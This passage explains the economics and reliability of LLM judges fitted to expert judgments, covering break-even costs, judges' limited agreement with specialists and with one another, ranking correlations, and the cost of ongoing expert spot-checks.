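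Fitting a judge is a fixed cost, so it saves money only when there are many answers to grade. For example, 100 hours of interviews at $150 an hour and 500 answers labeled by two experts at $25 per label would cost $40,000 in total. If the judge then cost ten cents per answer, it would become cheaper than a single expert after about 1,600 answers. Engineering and upkeep would add to the cost. Forum AI, for instance, keeps about 65% of its test prompts fixed and replaces the rest as a subject changes.

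LLM judges that haven't been fitted to expert judgments can do badly, as GPT-4o did on the Polish legal exam. Adding a second judge may not help either. Hwang and colleagues reran their evaluation with six LLM judges, which agreed with the specialists' preferences on 51.5% to 57.1% of pairs. The judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, so the judges shared most of their mistakes.

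The same study suggests that experts can hand a judge comparisons between products, but that its verdict is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a single answer. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.40 between the original judge's and the specialists' rankings of six AI systems, but only 0.25 between their rankings of reports on the same question.

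Some expert time has to go into checking the judge after it is in use. Having an expert grade 200 randomly chosen answers at $25 each costs $5,000. If the expert agrees with the judge on 90% of them, the true agreement rate is probably between 86% and 94%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of answer in the sample, so a new model or a new type of question requires a new sample.
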